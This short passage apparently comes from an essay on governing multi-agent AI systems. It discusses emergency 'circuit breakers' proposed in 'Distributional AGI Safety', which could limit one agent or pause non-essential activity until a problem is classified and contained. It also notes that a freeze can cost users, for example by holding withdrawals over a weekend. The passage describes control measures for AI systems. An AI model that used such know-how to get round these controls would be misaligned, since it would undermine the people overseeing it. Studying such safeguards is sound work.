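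Emergency rules would be safer if they could stop or slow activity but not permit anything new. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes "circuit breakers" like this, ranging from limits on a single agent to a pause in all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A freeze can still do damage. If the agent body stopped all withdrawals on a Friday evening, users might have to wait until Monday for the board to release their money.
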